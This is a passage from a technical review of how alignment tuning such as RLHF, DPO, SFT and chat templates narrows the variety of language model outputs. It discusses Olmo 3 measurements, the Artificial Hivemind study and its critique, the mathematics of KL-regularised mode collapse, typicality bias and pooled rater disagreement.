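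The table applies this to the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall in variety among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, and MBPP, like HumanEval, tests programming.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
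| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Many different texts can satisfy a format rule in IFEval, and the model used far fewer of them than before tuning. But on HumanEval, most of the lost variety came from programs that did not work.

The result for MBPP is less certain. Karouzos and colleagues put real narrowing at 83% for IFEval, below 10% for HumanEval and 38% for MBPP. But their averages give 62% for MBPP, as in the table, and a similar 65% for Think. Since 38% and 62% add up to 100%, they may have swapped the two parts in the published text. A separate measure of how much correct programs differ in structure also points to real narrowing on MBPP, where it fell from 0.93 to 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

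The split uses only prompts for which a model gave at least two correct answers. The base model has fewer of these than the tuned models, so its average leaves out more of the hard problems. If easy problems allow less variety, the split underestimates how much variety the tuned models lost.

Less variety among correct answers can matter even when the user wants only one answer. A common way to improve accuracy is majority voting, which samples several answers and takes the most frequent. It works best when the errors differ. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. A set of algebra problems gives a fairer comparison, because Think without reasoning and an RL-Zero model both scored about 49% on them. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model,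 whose correct answers were about twice as varied.

### Several answers gathered into one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, object that such scores overlook variety inside a single answer. If a user asks five times how to manage time better, a base model might suggest a calendar once, a to-do list once and fewer meetings once, and go off topic twice. A tuned model might give all three suggestions every time, so its answers would be nearly identical but the user would lose no useful suggestions.

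Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 contested questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each. On the contested questions, the average vocabulary overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. The chat model's answers were also about 11 times as long. To check whether the chat model had lost useful content, they had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer covered. On the open-ended questions, the chat model had included most of what was in the helpful base answers, and base answers with new content tended to be unhelpful.

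They found a similar change in stance. They used GPT-4 to sort the answers to the contested questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took one side, while the chat model gave many more answers that presented both sides. The chat model's stance also varied less from one answer to the next.

Prompting alone produced part of the change. When Lake and colleagues gave the base model a few examples of good assistant answers in the prompt, the overlap on open-ended questions rose from 0.11 to 0.24, more than half the way to the chat model's 0.34. Its answers also became much more helpful. Some narrowing therefore seems to come with acting as an assistant, whether a model learns to do so from training or from its prompt.

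This is good evidence that diversity scores can fall without a loss of information. It is weaker evidence that nothing worthwhile was lost, because the helpfulness ratings came from GPT-4, which is itself a tuned model and may undervalue unusual ideas that tuned models tend to leave out. The four stance categories also cannot show whether an answer that covers "both" sides has dropped a third position.

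The Olmo 3 results on contested questions fit this account but do not confirm it. On PRISM, embedding distance fell from 0.41 in the base model to 0.09 in both Think and Instruct. Instruct's entailment score fell from 1.09 to 0.95, so on balance its answers no longer contradicted one another. One would expect both results whether every answer set out the same range of views or every answer argued for the same side.

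Think's results are harder to interpret. Its answers were just as close in embedding distance, but its entailment score was 1.04, so contradictions still slightly outweighed agreement. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this reflects different stances or incoherence. The entailment measure could also be responsible, because it can score answers as contradictory when they only order their arguments differently. A better test would list the positions in a single tuned answer and check them against all the positions in a set of base answers.

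Combining several answers into one works for advice and arguments, but much less well for fiction, because a longer story is still one story and a writer who asks for another wants a different plot. An automatic judge preferred the stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's in about 97% of comparisons, so readers may well prefer them too. But the stories from Think and Instruct are much more alike than the base model's.

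## Whether different models give the same answers

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), found that models from different developers gave very similar answers to open-ended prompts. This suggests that a user who finds one model repetitive would often not get more variety by switching to another company's. A 2026 re-analysis found that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remains after allowing for that, but nobody has yet measured whether it exceeds the similarity among people's answers.

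### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They kept harmless English queries of 15 to 200 characters addressed to GPT-4 models, which left 37,426, and used GPT-4o to help sort them. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 queries with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a short blurb introducing a religion called The Next Exodus Society. It also includes some model answers, each rated by 25 people.

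More than 70 models each answered 100 of these queries 50 times, and the main analysis covers 25 of the models. The temperature was 1 and top-p was 0.9, so each token was drawn only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Jiang and colleagues then turned every answer into an embedding and measured the cosine similarity between answers to the same query.

Within a single model, the average similarity of the answers to a query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Across pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Sometimes two models produced exactly the same text.

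They also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each query, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model.

### A fairer comparison

A similarity of 0.8 looks very high next to Jiang and colleagues' baseline, which was the similarity between answers to different queries. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that almost anything would exceed this baseline. For example, a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen share no topic, vocabulary or format. Their median similarity for such pairs was 0.11, and only 0.05% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

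The missing comparison is between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Jiang and colleagues shared the answers of 43 of the original models with Schaeffer and colleagues, who looked for such pairs in two ways. For 15 prompts, the language model Claude Fable 5 assigned one core idea to each of 100 answers per prompt. For 50 prompts, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second.

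| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported them | 81% | 61% |

The figures in the last row come from a test of min-p, a sampling method that drops tokens much less probable than the most probable one. The figures under the ordinary settings were at least as high.

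Ordinary pairs of answers exceed a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They exceed 0.7 only 1.3 to 1.5 times as often, so that threshold is nearly useless for detecting repeated ideas. The similarity between models is also less striking than it first seemed, because the lowest average, 0.71, is about what one would expect from answers with different ideas.

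The same figures give a rough estimate of how often ideas repeat. Suppose every pair sharing an idea exceeds 0.8, and pairs with different ideas do so 20% or 32% of the time. Then between 43% and 52% of pairs must share an idea for 61% of all pairs to exceed 0.8. The true share would be higher if some pairs with the same idea fall below 0.8. This estimate is only a guide to the size of the effect, because it assumes the rows of the table are comparable even though they cover different sets of prompts and models.

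Both ways of identifying different ideas have weaknesses. The clusters come from the same embeddings used to measure similarity, and the labels come from a single language model. Models may also share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike, which would make the new baseline too high and hide some real similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found no sign of this on unrelated prompts, where answers from the same model were hardly more similar than answers from two different models (0.111 against 0.109), but they could not rule out a shared style within a topic.

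The count of eight models also needs a better comparison. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody has worked out what number to expect from varied models answering the same question.

The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, so a model that keeps using it may be reproducing a human habit. Answers from people would help most in testing this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts in a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

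### One dominant idea or two clusters

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of the answers in two dimensions and described two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver".

A two-dimensional plot can hide a lot of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them newer, and added 11 other topics. Two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Three clustering methods each found more than two clusters on every topic, although the number varied widely between methods. The clusters may reflect differences in wording as much as differences in ideas.

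Labelling each answer by what it compares time to gives a clearer result. "River" occurred in 80.5% of the 750 answers, followed by a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (Some answers contained several comparisons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) In answers from the 43 original models, "river" occurred in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. Both sets have one dominant comparison and many rare ones.

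The difference matters even when both patterns have the same effective number of ideas, defined here as the exponential of the entropy of the ideas' shares. The table compares two invented sets of answers, with one idea in each answer.

| | Two equal clusters | One dominant idea with a tail |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the ideas | 50% and 50% | 85%, then six ideas at 2.5% each |
| Effective number of ideas | 2.0 | 2.0 |
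| Chance that two answers share an idea | 50% | 73% |
| Different ideas expected in 50 answers | 2 | About 5 |

Someone who asks once or twice is more likely to get a repeat from the set with the dominant idea, but that set offers more variety to someone who asks 50 times or uses software that picks out unusual answers. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a tail of less common answers also makes retraining less necessary, because a different prompt can bring them out. Jiang and colleagues had called for changes to training after min-p failed to remove most of the similarity, but the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others, and rewording the prompt did raise the measured variety.

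However, much of this tail came from answers that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Five of the 15 models produced most of these 132 answers. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used "river", and the effective number of comparisons fell from 6.2 to 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model has its own tail, so someone who uses only one model may see less variety than the pooled figures suggest. But time was the least varied of the 12 topics within models, so the results for time probably overstate how repetitive the models are in general.

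Jiang and colleagues revised their paper after the critique. The first version is dated 27 October 2025 and the second 6 October 2026. The critique quotes them as saying that the answers form "just two primary clusters", but they now describe "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". They also accept that answers to other prompts are "not a matched baseline", and call training "another crucial component" of a solution. These changes meet several of the objections, though the new version doesn't cite the critique. The abstract still describes a pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect.

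### Whether newer models are more varied

Newer models have hardly improved by the cosine measure. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity within a model of 0.805 across 15 models and 12 topics, in line with the original study. But cosine similarity is a poor measure of which facts an answer contains. Wright and colleagues (2025) point out in *What and Whose Knowledge?* that "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a similarity of 0.94 to its negation.

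They therefore counted claims. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 phrasings for each topic. A language model then split the roughly 1.7 million answers into 70 million short factual claims. Two claims counted as the same if an entailment classifier found that each followed from the other. The score is the effective number of different claims per topic, calculated from their shares in the same way as for the metaphors. Because larger samples turn up more rare claims, Wright and colleagues cut the samples to a similar estimated completeness before comparing them.

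Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 produced more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o. When the researchers applied the cosine measure to the same answers, most of the improvement over time disappeared, which may explain why studies that rely on embeddings tend to find no progress.

No model's answers were as varied as the results of a web search. The top 40 Google results for each topic contained 3,110 effective claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was 15.7% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release for the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied. The real gap could be larger, because the searches used only the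 topic's name and the sample of search results was sometimes less complete than the models' samples.

Letting a model read search results before answering raised the average from about 940 effective claims to about 1,600. Larger models produced fewer effective claims than smaller ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to stronger memorisation. Smaller models might also score higher because they make more mistakes, since the score counts false claims as well as true ones. Counting false claims also makes it hard to say how much of any difference in variety is useful to readers.

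All 27 models had gone through alignment tuning, so the study cannot isolate its effect. A newer model's responses may be more varied because of its tuning, its pretraining data or something else that changed between versions. The main score also describes each model separately, so two models could each make thousands of distinct claims and still make the same claims as each other.

### Effects on people's own writing

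When people use models to edit their text, their writing can also become more alike. A study by Sourati and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, published in August 2026, analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers and Reddit stories. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, the researchers also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of texts by people. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21–50%. In 87% of cases, the new text scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. Most of the loss therefore seems to have been in style, though the Shannon example shows that a high score does not guarantee the same meaning.

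Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that variability in everyday writing dropped sharply, coinciding with the arrival of ChatGPT, and declined further with heavier use of language models. The timing is consistent with the models causing the drop, but the rewriting experiment is better evidence of cause.

### Separating tuning from pretraining data

Models from different companies could give similar answers because they learned from much the same web text or because their developers tuned them in similar ways. Jiang and colleagues leave open which explanation is right, and plan to run their test on base models.

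Comparing base models with their tuned versions would be a good first step towards explaining why models from different developers give similar answers. If the base models already favour the same ideas, tuning cannot be the whole cause. If only the tuned versions do, tuning is the most likely cause. However, a base model may not answer a request unless the prompt contains examples of good answers, and Lake and colleagues found that such examples make its answers more alike. Researchers would therefore need to give every model the same examples and compare the ideas in the answers, not their format.

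A stronger test would vary the pretraining data and the tuning data independently. Researchers could take two base models with different pretraining data and two sets of tuning examples and preferences, then tune one copy of each model on each set, which would give four models to compare.

| Pair of tuned models | If pretraining data cause the likeness | If tuning data cause the likeness |
|---|---|---|
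| Same base model, different tuning data | More alike | Less alike |
| Different base models, same tuning data | Less alike | More alike |

Part of this comparison is possible with published models. Tülu 3 405B and Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 405B share a base model but differ in their tuning. But their tuning data may not be fully independent, because developers often train on answers from other companies' models. Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, was trained partly on answers from OpenAI's models, so tuning could pass a tendency from one company's model to another's.

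Pretraining data are harder to separate, because two collections of English text with no document in common would still both contain many comparisons of time to a river. Models trained on different pages could therefore agree because the people who wrote those pages agree. Wright and colleagues' results on country-specific topics fit this kind of influence. For five of the eight countries they tested, the models' claims reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one, and for none was it the other way round. But all the questions were in English, which could have favoured the English version. Repeating them in the local language would help to show whether the models lack the local knowledge or only fail to use it when asked in English.

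## Why tuning on preferences narrows responses

When the KL penalty is weak, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives almost all the probability to the highest-scoring answer, even if raters barely preferred it. Other factors can add to the narrowing, including raters' preference for familiar text, the pooling of ratings from people who disagree, and the fixed format assistants learn to use.

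### How a slight preference becomes a near certainty

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y, and π(y) the tuned model's. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. That is only possible if this quantity is the same for every answer:

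r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The tuned model therefore keeps the reference model's answers but reweights them by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

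Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the 55% into a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The table shows the optimum that results from this gap. The last column is the effective number used earlier for ideas and claims.

| Penalty weight β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Effective number of answers |
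|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | About 1 in 500 million | 1.00 |

When the weight β is 1, the model gives A as often as raters prefer it. At 0.05, it gives B about once in 50 responses on average. But the size of β means little by itself, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

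*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested this kind of pressure on questions with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the group first and one that puts the individual first. With only two options, the researchers could calculate the reward and KL terms in their RLHF runs exactly instead of estimating them from samples. Weakening the KL penalty or training for longer made the favoured side more dominant in the models' ordinary answers, including on topics left out of training.

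Most of these runs used unanimous preferences, so they are better evidence about weak penalties than about slight majorities. To test how much tuning amplifies slight majorities, one could hold β at 0.1, start from an even split, and train on majorities of 55% and 60%. The formula predicts the models would then give the majority's answer 88% and 98% of the time.

### Targets with one peak

Dividing the optimum for one answer by the optimum for another removes Z:

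log[π*(A)/π*(B)] = log[π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to argue that developers' usual settings make a narrow model the target of training, so even perfect training with unlimited computing power would produce one. They count a target as having several peaks only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

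If the reference model gives two answers equally often, their relative likelihood after tuning depends, for a given β, only on the gap between their rewards. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other. No reward model is accurate enough to justify such a strong preference from such a small gap.

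If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum doesn't depend on the penalty strength β. Correct answers usually earn the same reward in training with verifiable rewards. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a one-peaked target, but the reference model already had that peak. Wrong answers become rarer at the optimum while correct ones keep their relative frequencies, so this part of the argument can't explain a loss of variety among correct answers.

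The remaining case is a rare answer with a higher reward than a common one. In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave a common answer a reward of 0.75 and an answer about 6.7 times rarer a reward of 1. By the formula, the two become equally likely at a β of about 0.13. Above that, the common answer dominates, and below it the higher-reward answer does. In the simulation, the dominant answer changed between 0.15 and 0.10, as predicted. Each pair of answers has its own balancing point, so in general no single β can make a large set of good answers equally likely.

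Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They train one model to write subtle mathematical mistakes and another to catch them, and they say that a KL penalty stops the first model from collapsing onto a few kinds of mistake. Their proof is that an exponential is never zero, so every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability.

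The proof is correct, but a non-zero probability doesn't guarantee variety that a user would notice. In the last row of the table above, B is still possible, but so unlikely that users will almost never see it. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the best answers as the penalty weight approaches zero.

### Why training can end up narrower than its target

The formula describes where training should end, but real training may end somewhere else. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, for instance, summaries became less varied rather than more varied under a higher KL penalty.

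One possible reason is that software often implements the penalty incorrectly. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined common ways of estimating the KL term from sampled answers. An estimate can have the right average value but a gradient that pushes the model in the wrong direction. One popular estimate has an average gradient of zero when added directly to the loss, so it should have the same effect as no penalty. Another, used in implementations of the reinforcement learning method GRPO, also gives a biased gradient. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy and stability on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, not variety, so their results show only that we can't assume a model has reached the theoretical optimum.

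Researchers also disagree about the effect of the KL divergence's direction. The usual version averages over the tuned model's own answers, and many researchers call it "mode-seeking" because it only lightly penalises the model for missing answers in the target distribution. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the loss of diversity on this property. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that it causes problems only when a model is too inflexible to match its target. A single bell curve can fit only one peak of a two-peaked distribution closely, but a flexible model can learn both.

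Even a very flexible language model may be unable to drop every wrong answer while keeping every correct one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why training then favours narrow models when the KL penalty has a small weight, β. Suppose training can reach only two models. The broad one is right 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.1 from the reference model. The narrow one repeats a few safe answers, is right 99.9% of the time, and has a KL divergence of 5. The narrow model's average reward is 0.049 higher and its penalty is 4.9β larger, so it scores better overall whenever β is below 0.01. Training can therefore remove correct answers that the exact optimum would keep.

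To separate these explanations, one could choose a task with few enough answers to list, calculate the target, and compare it with the trained model. If both are narrow, the objective is the cause. If only the model is narrow, the cause is either the optimisation or what the model can represent.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the trouble starts before any penalty enters, with the goal of maximising average reward. A model tries its common answers more often than its rare ones, so the common ones receive more of the updates. For a simplified model that chooses directly among outcomes, they derive:

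rate of change of log[p(A)/p(B)] = p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

Here p is the current probability of an answer and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average. Suppose A and B are both correct and earn 1, with probabilities of 50% and 25%, and the other 25% of answers are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 0.75, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.25. A's term is 0.125 and B's is 0.0625, so A becomes even more likely relative to B, although both are equally good. Under this equation, A's share of the correct answers rises from 67% to about 86% by the time only 1% of answers are wrong.

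This differs from the KL-penalised optimum, which would leave A's share at 67%. Without a penalty, every mixture of correct answers earns the same average reward, so once training shifts the mixture, nothing shifts it back. This explains how a model could lose correct answers that all earn the same reward, a loss that GX-Chen and colleagues left unexplained.

However, the result is weaker than its title suggests. The drift disappears if every possible answer earns the same reward, since every advantage is then zero. The equation also omits the effect of a KL penalty, which pulls the ratio towards the reference model's. The result depends, too, on how training updates the model. If each answer's score changed by its advantage alone, without multiplying by its probability, the ratio between A and B would stay the same.

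Sinha and colleagues also tested the idea on a grid where two destinations gave the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. With ordinary GRPO, the model reached both early on but eventually went to the first almost every time. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the model kept visiting both. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on puzzles with several valid solutions. On one set of causal graph puzzles, the model's samples covered 16% of the valid solutions after ordinary GRPO and 44% with the rescaled rewards.

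The improvement does not prove their diagnosis. Rescaling also gives rare correct answers a higher reward, so it would help even if the problem were the objective's target. A better test would use a correctly implemented KL penalty and continue training well after accuracy levels off. If the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers returned to its value in the reference model, the earlier imbalance would have been a temporary effect of training.

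### A taste for familiar text

So far the reward has stood for how good an answer is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it also measures how familiar the answer sounds. People find familiar text easier to process, and may therefore prefer it when two answers are equally good. The paper, which takes its name from a prompting technique it proposes, writes this typicality bias as an extra term in the reward:

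r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + ε

The true reward is the answer's real merit, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. The base model's probability π₀(y) serves as the measure of familiarity. If that model is also the reference for tuning, the optimum (leaving out the noise) becomes:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Answers of equal merit differ only in the first factor, which raises their probabilities to a power above 1. A low temperature does the same, but here the change is built into the model and applies to whole answers. In the earlier fruit example, an α of 0.57 and a β of 1 would change the shares of apple, banana and cherry from 60%, 30% and 10% to 72%, 24% and 4%. With β at 0.1, apple gets 99%. This happens even if raters have no particular preference for apples, as long as they generally favour the expected answer.

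To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of familiarity and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. An α of 0.57 means that a one-unit lead in log-probability gives an answer about a 64% chance of being preferred. The fruit example uses the estimate unadjusted, but the size of α depends on how one scales log-probability, so the example is not a forecast for real models.

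Even when two answers are equally correct, the more probable one may be clearer or better organised, so raters may have been rewarding quality rather than familiarity. To isolate typicality bias, researchers could ask people to compare answers that other judges find equally clear and useful but that differ in how expected they are. They could then train two models on the same prompts, one on the original preferences and one on a selection in which familiar and unfamiliar answers win equally often. If typicality bias matters much, the second model's responses should be clearly more varied.

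Typicality bias can explain why tuning makes the most common of several equally good answers more dominant. The exponential formula alone would keep those answers in the base model's proportions. The bias should matter less where a program checks the answer, because the program does not score familiar wording higher.

### Raters who disagree

Pooled preference data do not record which rater preferred which response, or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a judgement but is absent from the data, such as the rater's values or whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

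They prove that fitting a single reward to such data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. The result can contradict a majority. Suppose that 60% of raters would most like a town to close its main street to cars, would accept a trial closure, and like no change least. The other 40% prefer the trial, then no change, then full closure. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the pooled choices are:

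| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first option | What the fitted reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Full closure or trial | 60% | 42% |
| Full closure or no change | 60% | 78% |
| Trial or no change | 100% | 82% |

Most raters prefer full closure to a trial, but the trial gets the highest reward, about 0.31 above full closure. With a β of 0.1, a model tuned from a reference model that gives all three answers equally often would produce the trial about 95% of the time. A trial may be a sensible compromise, but the model would hardly ever propose full closure, the position most raters favour. The reward also doesn't record that the raters were split into two groups.

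Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even a perfect reward model would not solve the problem. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the tuned model virtually ignores a minority's preferences. Part of the problem is that the tuned model's answers depend on the reference model. In the 55/45 example, suppose the reference model gives A only 20% of the time. At the optimum, the tuned model gives A 23% of the time with a β of 1 and 93% with a β of 0.05. Only a β of about 0.13 would reproduce the raters' 55%. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, weighted so that the model gives answers in proportion to exp(r). In this example, that yields 55% regardless of the reference model. But matching the raters is desirable only when both answers are acceptable, not when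 one is a common misconception.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. Raters of the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases.

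Ali and colleagues then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models on each version. The table shows how much toxicity changed compared with the untuned models, as scored by GPT-4o mini. A larger fall is better.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
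| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement carries useful information, but averaging the ratings did nearly as well, and an average hides who disagreed, just as a pooled reward does. The benefit may come from preserving how strongly people felt, which a majority vote discards. Requiring unanimity also left far fewer answers to train on, which could account for much of its poor result.

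Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's, a difference of 0.035. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so a separate model for each group would still average over many different views.

The study measured toxicity and emotional awareness at a temperature of zero, where a model gives one answer per prompt, so it can't show whether any treatment preserves variety. To find out whether pooling raters' choices causes narrowing, researchers could ask each rater to judge the same pairs twice, which would separate stable differences between people from random error. They could then train one model on the pooled choices and another that also receives an identifier for each rater, and sample answers from the second using every identifier. If pooling is the cause, the second model's answers should vary more than the first's on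 questions where raters reliably disagree, and about as much on other questions.

### Causes outside preference optimisation

SFT can narrow a model's responses even without preference data. Its loss falls as the model gives more probability to the example answer. Dierking and colleagues point out that when each prompt has one target answer, the model with the lowest loss gives that answer every time. If the data contain several answers to a prompt, the model with the lowest loss gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. Real models never fit their data this exactly, but training pushes them towards it, and a model trained on answers from a few teacher models will tend to reproduce their patterns. The large drop in variety at SFT in Olmo 3 Think, which had two teachers, fits this account.

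To test whether the number of teachers affects variety, one could keep the prompts, the number of examples and the base model the same, and change only the source of the answers. For example, one training set could take every answer from a single teacher and another could spread them across twenty. If the number of teachers matters, the resulting models should differ in variety after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference tuning. It would also help to compare training on one answer per prompt with training on several.

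The format of a conversation can also narrow the answers. Chat models learn from text in which special markers show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, found that these chat templates make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at a high temperature. They fine-tuned the same model with several formats and found that variety depended mainly on whether the structural markers were present. Minimal formatting gave the most varied answers. But on structure-sensitive tasks such as school mathematics, models did better when the format matched the one used in training, so removing the template can worsen performance on these tasks.

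A plausible explanation is that the markers cue assistant-style answers, because they appeared only before such answers in training. This cause is comparatively easy to isolate, because researchers can give the same model the same request with and without the template. They would also need to check the quality of the answers, since without the template the model may produce varied nonsense instead of responding to the request.

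Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, measure the branching factor, roughly the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. Alignment tuning sharply lowered it right from the start of an answer. In one example, it fell from 12 to 1.2. Because the options multiply at each step, a branching factor of 1.2 allows only about 38 effective continuations over twenty tokens (1.2^20), while a factor of 2 would allow about a million. The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both tuned and untuned models.

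They hypothesise that tuned models tend to open with words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable continuations that the base model had already learned. They found that giving a base model such openings also lowered its branching factor, which supports this hypothesis. Lake and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put example answers in the prompt.

The opposite experiment would show how much of the narrowing depends on the opening. Researchers could take the first few words from a base model's varied answers and have the tuned model continue each one. If the continuations are about as varied as the base model's own, the narrowing comes mainly from how the tuned model starts its answers. If they soon converge on the same content, tuning has also narrowed what comes later. Neither result would explain why the tuned model favours certain openings, which it could have learned from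 the SFT examples or from raters who liked a familiar start.

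## Ways to restore variety

The easiest way to get answers that are more varied but still acceptable is to ask a model for several at once, though their quality tends to fall. Raising the temperature mostly adds nonsense when a model's probability is concentrated on a few answers. Retraining can increase variety more, but most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

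### Temperature and min-p

Suppose someone asks a tuned model to name a shade of blue, and each shade is a single token. The model gives azure a probability of 97%, navy 2.9% and zaffre, a deep cobalt blue, 0.001%. Another 10,000 tokens, which make no sense as answers, share the remaining 0.1% equally. Raising the temperature changes these probabilities as follows.

| Temperature | Azure | Navy | Zaffre | Nonsense |
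|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 2.9% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 76% | 7% | 0.04% | 17% |
| 2 | 23% | 4% | 0.07% | 73% |

At a temperature of 2, zaffre is about 70 times as likely as before, but it still appears less than once in 1,000 answers. Nonsense tokens gain far more probability in total because there are so many of them.

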